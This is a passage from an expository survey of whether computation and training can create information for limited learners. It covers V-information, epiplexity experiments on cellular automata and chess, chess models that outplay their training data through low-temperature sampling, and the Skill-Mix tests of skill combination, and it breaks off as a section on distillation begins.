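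Dembski and Marks then ask where this information came from. If all possible searches average the blind success rate p, at most a fraction p/q of them succeed with probability q or more, since otherwise the average would be higher. Picking one of these good searches at random therefore takes at least log₂(q/p) bits of information, as much as the search adds over blind search. They conclude that the information must have existed before the search began. Both men support intelligent design, and they have used the argument against the claim that Darwinian evolution can create biological information.

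The argument fits some programs well. In *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986), the biologist Richard Dawkins described a program that turned random letters into a line from *Hamlet* by repeatedly altering them and keeping the version closest to that line. The program contained the line from the start, just as Ashby's symbol-by-symbol test would have to contain the finished identity. Dawkins used the program to illustrate cumulative selection and acknowledged that evolution has no such distant target.

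The instructions for the summit search, by contrast, do not mention where the summit is, and they work equally well on any other path with a single summit. The height readings supply the location. The search does rely on the path having only one summit, as Dembski and Marks can reply, and on a path with random heights it would do no better than blind search. But a path can have a single summit without anyone having known the answer or designed the landscape. The conclusion that someone supplied the information also depends on treating the search and its problem as draws from all possible ones, an assumption that Goldblum and colleagues reject for learning.

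### Why a proof can be informative

Philosophers found the same puzzle in logic. In the early 1950s, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap measured a statement's information by the possibilities it excludes. "It is raining" excludes every possibility in which it is dry, while "it is raining or it is not" excludes nothing. The conclusion of a valid argument is true in every case where the premises are true, so it excludes only possibilities that the premises already exclude. By this measure, Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes adds no information to the axioms, although anyone who reads it for the first time seems to learn something.

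The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called this "the scandal of deduction". In *Logic, Language-Games and Information* (1973), he distinguished two kinds of information. Depth information counts only consistent possibilities, so deduction never increases it. Surface information also counts descriptions whose contradictions have not yet been found. For example, a village barber who shaves exactly those villagers who do not shave themselves may sound possible until one asks whether he shaves himself. A proof can increase surface information by exposing such contradictions, which often requires considering more individuals and how they are related. No program can find all the hidden contradictions in general, so nobody can avoid the need for proofs by calculating depth information directly.

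Hintikka's distinction does not help with propositional logic, which deals only with whole statements joined by words such as "and", "or" and "not". A table can list every combination of true and false, so by Hintikka's measure there are no hidden contradictions and the deductions are uninformative. In *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction* (2009), Marcello D'Agostino and Luciano Floridi object that the table soon becomes too large to use. With 100 separate statements it has about 10³⁰ rows, and no known method is fast in every case.

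D'Agostino and Floridi measure how informative a deduction is by how deeply a reasoner must nest temporary assumptions to reach the conclusion. If the butler or the cook did it, and the butler did not, then the cook did, which follows without any temporary assumption. A second argument starts from the premises that the butler or the cook did it, and that either of them would have taken the key. To conclude that the key is gone, one has to assume that the butler did it, then that the cook did, and see that both lead to the same result. D'Agostino and Floridi call such an assumption "virtual information" because the premises do not contain it. For any fixed depth of nesting, the time a program needs to check whether a conclusion follows grows only moderately with the length of the argument, but it grows steeply as the permitted depth rises. The measure reflects difficulty rather than importance,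 so a contrived puzzle can score as high as a useful theorem.

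## Can computation alone give a limited learner something new to learn?

In the conservation laws, information includes everything an observer could work out with unlimited computing power. Real learners have limited computing power, so the amount of information is different for them. Pseudorandom generators, the programs that supply most of the "random" numbers in computing, show how large the difference can be.

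A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string, the seed, into a much longer one. One common design encrypts the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, using the seed as the key. If a 256-bit seed produces a billion bits of output, the output's entropy is still at most 256 bits, because the seed determines all of it. An observer with unlimited time could try all 2²⁵⁶ seeds, find the one that fits the first few hundred bits and predict the rest without error. But 2²⁵⁶ is about 10⁷⁷, which is too many seeds for any computer to try.

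Cryptographers build this limit into their definition of a good pseudorandom generator. Its output must pass every statistical test that runs in polynomial time, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the seed's length. The output passes a test if the test accepts it as often as it accepts truly random bits, apart from a negligible difference. No polynomial-time program can therefore predict the next bit noticeably better than by guessing. Ordinary programs can also safely use pseudorandom numbers, because if a sorting program ran noticeably slower with them, timing it would be a test that the generator fails.

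Nobody has proved that such generators exist. They exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is a well-known candidate.

The same billion bits thus contain 256 bits of randomness for an unlimited observer and about a billion for a limited one, and a short deterministic program produced the extra randomness. But this randomness is useless to a learner because it has no pattern the learner could find. To ask whether computation can also produce something worth learning, we need measures that account for the learner's limits.

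### Information that an observer can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, proposed one such measure. Let Y be what the observer wants to predict and X the data available. The observer may use only models from a set V, such as all neural networks of a certain size. H_V(Y|X) is the lowest average loss that any model in V can reach when it sees X, and H_V(Y) is the lowest without X. The usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

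I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|X)

If V, the set of models the observer can use, contains every possible function, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information. If V is smaller, processing the data can increase usable information. For example, let X be two tosses of a fair coin, and let Y be whether they differ. X determines Y, so the mutual information is 1 bit. Suppose the observer can use only models that give each toss a weight and add up the results. Neither toss alone helps predict Y, so the best weights are zero and the usable information is 0 bits. If a program first replaces one of the tosses with a mark for "same" or "different", these models can predict Y perfectly, and the usable information rises to 1 bit.

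Xu and colleagues give a more realistic example, messages encrypted with RSA, whose encryption key is public. With unlimited computation, anyone could derive the plain text from the encrypted text or vice versa, so both carry the same Shannon information about the sender's plans. But a program that can only process ordinary language gets almost nothing from the encrypted version, so decrypting the messages increases the information it can use. Similarly, a network that turns the pixels of a photograph into features such as edges and ears cannot add information about what the photograph shows, but it makes that information easier to use.

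Unlike mutual information, V-information can be asymmetric. Two large primes give a limited observer all the information about their product, but the product gives it almost none about the primes.

One practical advantage of V-information is that researchers can estimate it from samples, while Shannon information is hard to estimate for high-dimensional data such as images. If the set of models is not too rich and the losses are bounded, the error in the V-information estimate typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples. Researchers can also calculate usable information for a single example. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that this figure is negative when the model would have predicted better by ignoring the input.

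V-information measures how well an observer can predict, not how much it had to learn to do so, so a two-line program and a billion-parameter network could have the same score. Finzi and colleagues also object that V limits which models the observer may use but not the time needed to find a good one, so realistic training may never reach the best model in the set.

### Separating structure from noise

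Epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", is meant to fill this gap by measuring the length of the model that a limited observer would learn. It builds on the two-part code, in which a sender first transmits a program that gives a probability for every possible dataset, then transmits the actual dataset in a code based on those probabilities. A longer program is worth sending if it shortens the second part by more than the extra length of the program.

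Finzi and colleagues add a time limit. The program must be able to produce samples, and to calculate the probability of any given dataset, within T steps. Among all such programs, P* is the one that gives the shortest two-part code on average:

P* = the program P that minimises |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

S_T(X) = |P*|

H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and E is the average over the possible datasets X. The epiplexity, S_T, measures the structure the observer can find, and the time-bounded entropy, H_T, measures what still looks random to that observer.

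If X is n random bits, a very short program that treats all strings as equally likely does as well as any, so the epiplexity S_T is tiny and the time-bounded entropy H_T is about n. If X is a string of alternating zeros and ones, a short program predicts everything, and both are tiny. Finzi and colleagues prove that pseudorandom bits resemble the random case for a polynomial-time observer, with time-bounded entropy of almost n and epiplexity that stays close to a constant. High epiplexity requires patterns that take a long program to describe but shorten the description of the data by more than the length of that program.

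An earlier measure, called sophistication, was meant to separate structure from noise without a time limit, but it has two drawbacks here. First, a theorem by Gregory Chaitin implies that no given set of axioms can prove that any particular string has a sophistication above a certain constant, often no more than a few thousand bits. Second, with unlimited time, much of what looks complex has a short description. For example, the swirls in two mixing fluids can be described by the laws of motion and a starting state.

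### Two ways to estimate epiplexity

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues use neural networks. For each computing budget, they vary the size of the network and the amount of training to find the shortest two-part code. They count the bits someone would need to repeat the training, because counting every bit in the finished weights would greatly overstate what a large network had learned from a little data.

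The simpler method uses the loss curve. Imagine that a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes the first token using the network's predictions, both train their networks on that token, and they move on to the next. At the end, the receiver has the training data and a trained network, and the length of the whole message is the sum of the losses along the way. Subtracting the bits that the trained network would need to encode the same data leaves an estimate for the network itself:

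S_T ≈ Σ (loss on each token during training − the final network's loss on that token)

On a graph, this is the area between the loss curve and its final value. If the loss falls steadily from 5 bits per token to 3 over a million tokens and then stops falling, the area is a million bits. On random data the loss never falls, and on very simple data it falls almost at once, so the area is small in both cases.

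This method is not rigorous. Each of the two code lengths is only an upper limit on the information it represents, and subtracting one upper limit from another does not produce an upper limit. The calculation also does not guarantee that a program of the estimated length would run within the time allowed.

A more rigorous method uses two networks. A teacher trains on real data, and a student trains on tokens drawn at random from the teacher's predictions. The method measures the length of a message from which a receiver could rebuild the student in a known amount of time. The message does not have to encode the randomness in the real data, because any typical token will do. Its length is the sum, over the whole of training, of what each token adds, which is roughly the divergence between the two networks. This divergence is the average number of extra bits needed to encode the teacher's tokens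 using the student's predictions. If the teacher gives heads a probability of 90% and the student gives it 50%, the divergence is 0.53 bits per toss. It falls to zero as the student's predictions approach the teacher's.

The teacher–student method usually takes two to ten times as long as estimating from the loss curve. In experiments by Finzi and colleagues, the loss-curve estimates were typically several times larger than the teacher–student estimates, but both methods ranked the datasets in a similar order. The researchers recommend the loss curve only for rough comparisons.

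### Three rules for a row of cells

Finzi and colleagues used elementary cellular automata to test whether computation can create structure. Each automaton is a row of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell's new state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. A rule sets the new state for each of the eight possible combinations of three cells, so eight bits specify a rule, and there are 256 rules.

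The researchers ran several rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained networks to predict the final row from the starting row. They estimated both quantities for 100 million tokens of final rows.

| Rule | A cell's next state | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour's state | Low | Low |
| 30 | Its left neighbour's state, but flipped if the cell itself or its right neighbour is on | High | Low |
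| 54 | Its own state, but flipped if either neighbour is on | Medium | High |

In all three cases, the starting row and the rule determine the final row, so an observer with unlimited computing power who knows both has nothing left to learn. The three tasks were very different for the networks, which had to discover the rule and apply it 48 times within a fixed budget.

Under rule 15, every cell flips and the row moves one place at each step. After 48 steps the flips have cancelled out and the row has moved 48 places, and the networks learned this quickly. Under rule 30 they made no progress. Under rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly. This rule produces small patterns called gliders, which travel along the row and collide in regular ways. A network that learns how gliders move and what happens when they collide can predict part of the final row without working through every step.

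Rules 30 and 54 are almost the same program. Each flips one cell's value if either of two other cells is on, and both take the same number of steps to run. Yet Rule 30 produces noise, while Rule 54 produces patterns that a limited learner can learn. So neither a program's length nor the computation spent running it determines how much structure its output has for such a learner.

Finzi and colleagues derive a useful guide for generating training data. If a short, fast program can undo a transformation, the transformation can add little to the total of epiplexity and time-bounded entropy, so interesting data should come from functions that are hard to reverse. Rule 30, which researchers believe is hard to reverse, shows that this property alone does not guarantee interesting data.

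### When predicting takes more than producing

In two further experiments, Finzi and colleagues hid part of the input. The first applied only four steps of rule 30 to a row of 32 cells, a computation that a network can learn. They deleted between zero and five cells from the starting row and trained the network to predict the result one cell at a time. The program that generated the data only had to apply the rule and delete the cells. To predict the result as well as possible, the network had to work out which starting rows were consistent with the cells it had seen so far.

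The loss fell to the theoretical minimum of one bit per hidden cell, and the computation needed to reach it grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells. This growth would be expected if the network tried every possible starting row and discarded those that did not fit, but it is only indirect evidence that the network worked that way. Epiplexity also rose with the number of hidden cells.

The other experiment used Markov chains, sequences in which the probability of each symbol depends only on the symbol before it. The chains had eight symbols, so a table with one row for each symbol gives all the probabilities. For every sequence of 512 symbols, the researchers drew a new random table and showed the network only some of its rows. The network could read the next symbol's probabilities from the current symbol's row if that row was visible, and otherwise had to estimate them from what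 had followed that symbol earlier in the sequence.

The program that generated the sequences had the full table, so it never estimated anything. But the networks learned first to read the table and later to estimate missing rows, and they reached the lowest loss possible with both methods. Epiplexity was higher with some rows hidden than with all or none hidden, because only the mixed case required both methods.

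Training produced the estimation procedure even though the generating program does not contain it. The program does imply the procedure, because anyone who knew how the sequences arose could use probability theory to derive the best way to predict them.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, illustrated the same point with a murder mystery in a 2019 talk that Finzi and colleagues quote. He argued that a model able to predict the murderer's name, which the text reveals near the end, must have worked it out from the evidence. The novelist did not have to solve the mystery, since a novelist can choose the murderer first and then plant the clues.

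Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, made a similar argument in a 2023 essay, "GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators". He imagined a list on the internet in which each entry gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes. Whoever made the list only had to pick the primes and multiply them, but a model that reads from left to right has to factorise the product to predict the primes. Predicting a text can therefore take more intelligence than writing it, and a model may need abilities beyond those of the people who wrote its training data.

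The argument holds for perfect prediction, but it doesn't show that training will produce the ability. If the primes are large enough, the network will never learn to factorise the products, and its loss on those digits will stay high. Each additional hidden cell multiplied the computation required, and hiding 40 would leave about a trillion starting rows to consider.

Training can also reward a difficult inference only weakly. If a mystery has eight equally likely suspects, knowing the murderer saves three bits in predicting the name, while a novel of 100,000 words contains about half a million bits. Training on one such novel therefore does very little to reward learning to solve mysteries. The reward would be greater if the same kind of inference helped with many other texts, as careful reading surely does. Naming the murderer correctly is also weak evidence that a model worked out the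 answer from the clues, because it might have learned that the murderer in such books is often the character who seems least likely.

This gap between predicting and producing also occurs in models that don't predict one token at a time. Any model trained to give its data a high probability has to estimate how likely a given example is, which can be much harder than producing a new one. For example, variational autoencoders, which are often used for images, are trained with a network that infers the hidden factors behind each picture. That network isn't needed to generate new pictures.

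### The order of the data and the size of the budget

Yudkowsky's list would be easy to predict if each entry gave the primes first. In Shannon's theory, the total information in two things is the same whichever comes first, but the order can matter a great deal for an observer with limited computation. Finzi and colleagues prove this for one-way permutations, which are one-way functions that match each input string with a unique output string of the same length. The total time-bounded entropy is higher when the observer sees the output before the input.

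They then tested this on chess games from Lichess, putting the moves either before or after the final position. When the moves come first, the network can work out the position by following them. When the position comes first, the network has to infer how the game might have reached it. The position-first version had both higher time-bounded entropy and higher epiplexity, so it was harder to predict, but the network also learned more from it. With small computing budgets the difference disappeared, probably because the networks learned only superficial patterns that both versions shared.

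To test whether the extra structure was useful, Finzi and colleagues further trained networks of ten million parameters on two other tasks, with 50,000 examples of each. Networks from both versions did about equally well on difficult chess puzzles, but those that had seen the position first were clearly more accurate at judging which side was ahead and by how much. The researchers suggest that predicting moves from the final position gives a network a richer representation of the board. The results fit this explanation, but better accuracy on one of two tasks does not show what the network represents internally.

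A larger computing budget usually reveals more structure, but not always. In another experiment with rule 54, over 64 steps, some networks predicted the final row directly, while others also wrote out the row after every fourth step. The calculation included the second group's extra tokens. With small budgets, direct prediction gave the shorter code, and epiplexity rose as the networks learned more about the gliders. Above a certain budget, writing out the steps gave the shorter code, and epiplexity dropped sharply, probably because these networks had learned the rule itself and applied it repeatedly.

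Here the elaborate knowledge of gliders was a substitute for computation, and a learner with enough compute to run the rule no longer needed that knowledge. Finzi and colleagues see AlphaZero's network the same way, because a short program that searched every possible line of play would play perfectly if it ever finished. They do not expect this drop to be common with natural data. A simulation of basic physics could in principle replace much of what we know about the world, but nobody could run it.

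### How much of this is proved?

These experiments measured large effects, but the theorems behind them establish much less. Finzi and colleagues prove that, if one-way functions exist, some data have an epiplexity that grows at least in proportion to log n, where n is the number of bits in the data. For a trillion bits, log₂ n is only about 40. The proof also doesn't identify any such data; it shows only that they exist.

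Finzi and colleagues' estimates of epiplexity for real data are much larger. They derive a formula from published measurements of how loss falls with scale. For very large networks and a trillion tokens of text, it gives about 90 billion bits, or around 3% of the total. This formula relies on the less rigorous loss-curve method, and no theorem comes close to confirming a figure that large. Even with the more rigorous method, researchers find only the shortest code among the networks they tried. For example, if Finzi and colleagues had not tested networks that wrote out the steps of rule 54, they would have overestimated its epiplexity at large budgets.

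The general claim that a model can contain much more structure than the program that generated its data is also unproved. The Kolmogorov complexity of data is at most the length of the program that generated it, plus a constant and the length of any random input. Finzi and colleagues write that "it seems likely" that no similar limit holds for epiplexity, even for observers with somewhat more time than the generating program had. The experiments with hidden inputs support this conjecture, but a few examples cannot rule out such a limit.

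High epiplexity also does not guarantee that what a model learns will be useful elsewhere. It measures how much structure there is, not what the structure is about, and detailed knowledge of gliders may not help with French grammar. Only a few comparisons suggest that epiplexity tends to go with useful learning. In one, text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess games and then small images, where more than 99% of the information was unpredictable detail. This matches the common experience that training on text helps with a wider range of tasks than training on images. In another, a method of choosing training text that improved a language model's test results also raised the estimated epiplexity. But that method favours text on which the loss is falling quickly, so it tends to increase the area under the loss curve almost by design.

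Vivekananda, Bettadapura and Subramanian (2026), in *Compositional Objectives*, show how an objective based on structure can miss what is useful. They trained image networks to maximise a quickly calculated substitute for epiplexity. They prove that two networks can get the same score even though a simple classifier using their outputs is always right with one and no better than chance with the other. They also trained networks on over a million photographs from ImageNet, without using the labels. The version whose outputs were by far the easiest to predict classified only 3.3% of photographs correctly, while a less predictable version reached 7.0%. They trained each version only twice, and briefly, so the accuracies are low and uncertain. The proof concerns the substitute formula, but Finzi and colleagues give the same warning about epiplexity itself.

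### Does computation create information or uncover it?

Finzi and colleagues say that computation can create information. *Data Checklist* (2024), which uses V-information to test datasets, describes the same effect differently. A well-chosen feature of the data may be easier to learn from than the data themselves, but it "can only make existing information more usable". On this view, a decrypted message contains the same information as the encrypted one, and rule 54 and the starting row already implied the gliders. This description also fits Zenil and colleagues' view of the conservation laws as a ceiling.

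The dispute over whether computation can create information is mainly about words. Both sides accept that computation doesn't increase Shannon information and that a limited observer can predict better afterwards. They would expect the same result from every experiment described here. Computation can create information if the word means what a particular learner can use or has to learn, but it only uncovers information if the word means whatever an unlimited observer could work out.

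The wording still matters because people draw practical conclusions from it. Someone who hears that processing cannot add information may conclude that a model has nothing to gain from program-generated data. The experiments contradict this, since networks learned a great deal from the output of an eight-bit rule and learned to estimate missing probabilities from a program that never did so. If people are told that computation creates information, they may expect it to supply outside facts that its inputs lack. V-information rules this out too, because if X and Y are independent, X gives no usable information about Y for any set of models, however much X is processed.

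How much a particular learner can gain from computation is an empirical question, and the answer depends on how much computation it can do and what it already knows. For example, a reader learns something new from a decrypted message if breaking the code would have taken them longer than the age of the universe, but not if they could have broken it in a second.

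## How can a model that imitates people outperform them?

Developers train a base model to predict what people wrote, but training a model to imitate people does not always limit it to their level of skill. Zhang and colleagues trained a chess model that outplayed everyone in its training games, and they call such cases transcendence.

Their definition starts from k sources. For each input x, such as a chess position, source i gives every possible output y a probability, fᵢ(y|x). A reward r(x,y) measures how good an output is, and R(f) is the average reward that f earns on the test inputs. A trained model f̂ transcends its sources if it earns more than the best of them:

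R(f̂) > max R(fᵢ)

This compares averages, so a model can transcend its sources and still play worse than some of them in many positions.

### Why exact imitation is not enough

Zhang and colleagues first consider an ideal learner, which has unlimited data and can represent any function. They assume that for every input, each source is equally likely to have supplied the output. The learner then gets the lowest loss by reproducing the average of its sources:

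f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y|x)

Playing this way is equivalent to copying a randomly chosen source on every move. The model's reward is therefore the average of the sources' rewards, which cannot exceed the highest of them. If three players find the best move in 50%, 60% and 70% of positions, the model finds it in 60%.

### Sampling temperature

In practice, people rarely use a model's probabilities unchanged. The program that picks the next token usually has a setting called the temperature, T, which adjusts them:

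p_T(y) = p(y)^(1/T) / Σ p(y′)^(1/T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the output probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures make the most probable outputs even more likely, and near zero the program almost always picks the most probable one.

Suppose a player knows the best of four moves but picks one of the four at random 40% of the time. The player makes the best move 60% + 10% = 70% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. A model that imitates the player perfectly also makes the best move 70% of the time when sampled at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1, so the best move's probability becomes 0.49 / (0.49 + 3 × 0.01), or about 94%. As the temperature approaches zero, this probability approaches 100%, even though the model learned only from a player who makes the best move 70% of the time.

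Averaging two players' moves can also correct their mistakes when neither player would improve alone. Suppose each makes the best move 40% of the time and a favourite blunder 60% of the time, but their blunders differ. Averaged over both players, the best move has a probability of 40% and each blunder 30%, so the best move is the most likely. But if most players share a blunder, lowering the temperature makes the model worse. The last column of the table assumes the shared blunder has a probability of 50%, the best move 30% and two other moves 10% each.

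| Temperature | Best move: one player, random mistakes | Best move: two players, different blunders | Best move: shared blunder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 40% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 47% | 25% |
| 0.25 | 99.9% | 61% | 11% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues prove that all sufficiently low temperatures produce transcendence if and only if always choosing the most probable output beats the best source. Choosing that output is in effect a vote among the sources, and the majority of three independent reports can be right more often than any one of them.

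### The chess experiment

To test this, Zhang and colleagues used about a billion games played on Lichess between January and October 2023. They trained separate models on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. Each model played 300 games against Stockfish, a chess program, at three levels rated about 1550, 1840 and 2140. A model lost if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

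At a temperature of 0.001, the models capped at 1000 and 1300 both reached about 1500. They exceeded their caps only at low temperatures, as the theory predicts. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap at any temperature.

The researchers also examined 100 games by the model capped at 1000. For each position, they had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after the move the model made at the low temperature and after each of 100 moves sampled at a temperature of 1. The low temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about 2 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players lose through occasional blunders, which a vote removes. Even so, the model's move matched Stockfish's first choice only 30% of the time, up from 23%.

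After about move 16, most positions occur only once in the data, so the vote cannot be a literal count of the moves played in each position. The model must have learned something that applies across similar positions. As evidence, Zhang and colleagues show that its internal states tend to group positions by which side is winning.

They suggest that the model capped at 1500 failed because its players' moves were less varied. A player rated 1000 may resemble a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, while a 1500 player may lack the knowledge of a 2000 player. They found that players' choices did become less varied as the cap rose, but they could measure this only in common positions, mostly openings and endgames. With only three caps, the results also fit a simpler explanation. A network of this size that isn't given the board position may be unable to play much above 1500, whatever games it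 is trained on.

Lower temperatures also improved several language models' answers on a reading test based on Wikipedia. That experiment compared each model with itself at other temperatures, not with the people who wrote its training text, so it supports the claim about temperature but does not show transcendence.

### Learning from the right source

People often share misconceptions, so a vote can fail on questions that most people get wrong. Abreu and colleagues therefore distinguish three ways a model can transcend its sources. Skill denoising removes scattered errors, as in the chess model. Skill selection means answering each question as the sources who know about it would. Skill generalisation means combining knowledge from different sources to answer questions that none of them could.

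Selection can work even at a temperature of 1 if sources are more likely to answer the questions they know best. Suppose a lawyer answers 90% of legal questions correctly and 50% of questions about cryptography, and a cryptographer does the reverse. On an even mixture of questions, each gets 70%. If each writes 80% of the text on their own subject, an exact imitator gets 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%.

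For two sources, a and b, Abreu and colleagues prove that this kind of transcendence requires

E[(r_a − r_b)(g_a − g_b)] > 0

Here r_a is source a's expected reward on a given question, g_a is the probability that a wrote the text about that question, and E is the average over the test questions. On the whole, each source must write more about the questions it answers better.

They tested this with an invented world of about 25,000 people, places and other things, linked by 54,500 facts. They copied the structure from the database Wikidata and replaced the names, so the model could not have learned the facts in pre-training. They divided the facts into 5,000 clusters and gave each simulated expert accurate knowledge of some clusters, covering only 1% or 10% of the facts. When there were enough experts and they wrote mostly about what they knew, the model trained on their writing answered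 almost every question correctly. Its accuracy fell as the experts wrote more about subjects they did not know.

This demonstrates selection, but the wrong answers appear to have been random substitutions, so it is a weak test of whether selection works on misconceptions that many people share. For the truth to be the most common answer in those cases, the experts must write more in total than the people who share the mistake. If ten people in a hundred know the truth and the other ninety share one mistake, each of the ten must write more than nine times as much as each of the others.

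Generalisation was harder, and even a larger model answered only about a third of the two-step questions that needed a fact from each of two experts. Abreu and colleagues attribute its successes to a preference for simple rules. A model can memorise the answer to every two-step question, or it can store the individual facts and a general procedure for linking two of them. The second solution becomes simpler once two-step training questions outnumber the individual facts by enough to offset the added complexity of the procedure.

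The experiment had 80,000 two-step examples and only 54,500 facts, yet the model got most of the new questions wrong. A preference for simplicity may explain why the model could link facts at all, but it does not predict how well. Rewording the passages about single facts raised accuracy only from 34% to 37%, and rewording the two-step examples made no difference. Writing out the intermediate step helped far more, because it splits a question that no expert could answer into two that experts could, so the model only has to select the right expert for each.

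### Combinations of skills

Similar reasoning applies to skills. There are about 2.5 × 10²⁷ ways to choose eight skills from 10,000, far more than any training text could illustrate. A model that has learned 10,000 separate skills and can use most combinations of eight must therefore be able to use many combinations it has never seen.

In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Arora and Goyal (2023) argue that larger models should acquire this ability. They assume that understanding a passage takes several skills, drawn at random from a long list, and that multiple-choice questions can test whether a model has understood it. They define a model's competence at a skill as its success rate on passages that need that skill, and its competence at a pair of skills as its success rate on passages that need both.

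Arora and Goyal take the rate of improvement from published measurements. Part of a language model's loss is unavoidable, because people can continue a text in many ways. The rest roughly halves with each tenfold increase in parameters and data. They assume that mistakes in understanding fall at about the same rate. Because passages mix skills at random, only a few skills can have an error rate far above the average.

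Suppose a model misunderstands 10% of passages, and one ten times larger misunderstands 5%. If passages are joined at random in twos, and a joined passage counts as misunderstood when either half is, the larger model misunderstands just under 10% of the joined passages. This is about the same rate as the smaller model on single passages. Each joined passage also contains twice as many skills, which can be grouped into random pairs. The calculation that guaranteed the smaller model's competence at single skills therefore guarantees the larger model's competence at pairs. A second tenfold increase extends the guarantee to groups of four, and a third to groups of eight.

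The theory assumes that the loss on new text keeps falling, and does not explain how a network combines skills. If new text consists mostly of unseen combinations, a model that predicts it well must be handling them. Real texts also don't mix skills at random. Legal reasoning, for example, occurs more often with formal language than with nursery rhymes. Arora and Goyal add that the guarantee covers only passages like those in the training data, and that a model may still fail at many combinations. *An Information Theory of Compute-Optimal Size Scaling, Emergence, and Plateaus* (2024) instead proposes that a model builds advanced skills from simpler ones, and can combine a set of skills only if a chain of links connects every pair.

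### Counting the combinations

*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) tested the prediction on actual models. Each question gives the model k skills, picked at random from a list of 101, and one of 100 topics. The model has to write a short text on the topic that uses all the skills. For example, it might have to write two sentences about sewing that contain a metaphor, an irrelevant distraction and an argument of the form "if P then Q; P; therefore Q". The text may have at most k − 1 sentences, so at least one sentence has to use more than one skill. When the researchers tried the test themselves with four skills, they took over seven minutes per question.

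GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, did far better than the others. Meta's LLaMA-2-70B-Chat got full marks on 28% of combinations of two skills and only 2% of combinations of three. In a stricter version, Yu and colleagues removed the 17 most common skills and gave no credit for a skill if the answer named it.

They then estimated how often each combination had appeared in training text. If a passage contains a given skill with probability p_s and a given topic with probability p_t, and skills and topics occur independently, then about p_s^k × p_t × L of L passages should contain a given combination of k skills and one topic. Using RedPajama, a public collection of training text, they estimated that p_s is at most 1.44%, p_t at most 0.22% and L at most 50 billion. The last column of the table gives the results of their formula for these figures.

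| Skills combined | GPT-4, full marks | GPT-4, stricter version | Expected passages per combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 94% | 95% | 23,000 |
| 3 | 68% | 66% | 330 |
| 4 | 52% | 48% | 5 |
| 5 | 36% | 12% | 0.07 |
| 6 | 29% | 8% | 0.001 |

For up to four skills, the average combination would have appeared in the collection several times, so good scores are not evidence that GPT-4 can combine skills in new ways. With five skills, at most 7% of combinations would have appeared, but GPT-4 succeeded with 12%. Even if it had succeeded with every combination in the collection, more than a third of its successes would have been with new ones. With six skills, almost all of its successes would have been with new combinations. Yu and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 goes beyond being a "stochastic parrot", a term the linguist Emily Bender and colleagues coined in 2021 for a model that stitches together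 pieces of its training text.

The result for five skills is fragile. It rests on at most 100 combinations, with three attempts at each, so a few more failures would have lowered the success rate from 12% to below the 10% needed to show that a third of the successes were new. The researchers also measured how common the skills were in passages of three sentences, although an answer with five skills may have four sentences. If a skill is a third more likely to appear in a passage a third longer, the expected number of passages per combination rises from 0.07 to about 0.29, and the argument fails. For six skills, where answers may have five sentences, the same correction gives about 0.02, so at least three-quarters of GPT-4's successes would still be new.

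The assumption that skills occur independently is another weakness, and Yu and colleagues checked it only for pairs of skills. If certain skills tend to occur together, as several rhetorical tricks might in a political speech, some combinations are much more common than the formula implies. OpenAI also has not published GPT-4's training data, which may be larger than RedPajama. GPT-4 also graded both its own answers and the sampled passages. When LLaMA-2-70B-Chat graded the original version instead, GPT-4 scored 63% for five skills and 27% for six.

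The count is good evidence that GPT-4 did not copy whole answers for six skills, but it does little to show how deeply the model combined them. A writer can illustrate five skills in four sentences by giving most of them a sentence each, which is easier than working them into a single argument. The prompt also supplied a definition and an example of every skill.

*Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?* (Zhao, Kaur and colleagues, 2024) tested whether smaller models could learn to combine skills. The researchers had GPT-4 write texts that used one, two or three skills, kept the 13,957 that earned full marks, and trained two models on them. All the texts that combined skills used literary and rhetorical ones. The researchers then tested the models on combinations of other skills, such as logic and reasoning about what people believe.

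With three of these held-out skills, LLaMA-2-13B-Chat's success rate rose from 4% to 37%, and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2's rose from 8% to 49%. The LLaMA model also improved with four skills, from 1% to 9%, although no training text combined more than three. Training only on one-skill texts left it at 5% with three skills, so most of its gain on that test came from training on texts that combined skills. The held-out skills were not entirely new, because they had appeared singly in the one-skill texts. Zhao and colleagues repeated the grading with Claude 3 Opus, a model from Anthropic, to check that GPT-4's grades were not biased towards models trained on its own writing, and the findings held.

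These results suggest that a model can learn a general ability to combine skills from a fairly small number of examples. The trained model combined more skills at once than any of those examples did, but it did not outperform GPT-4, which wrote them. On the full list of skills, it succeeded with 33% of combinations of three, compared with 68% for GPT-4 in the original test.

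## How can a student model outperform the teacher that labelled its data?

A model that imitates many people can score higher than any of them because their different mistakes cancel out. A student network can also score higher than a single teacher whose outputs it learned to reproduce, even though no other teachers' outputs offset that teacher's mistakes.

A very large network, or the average of several networks, often gives the best answers but needs too much computation to be practical. Researchers developed distillation to train a smaller network to copy it, hoping only to lose as little accuracy as possible.

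### What a teacher's probabilities contain

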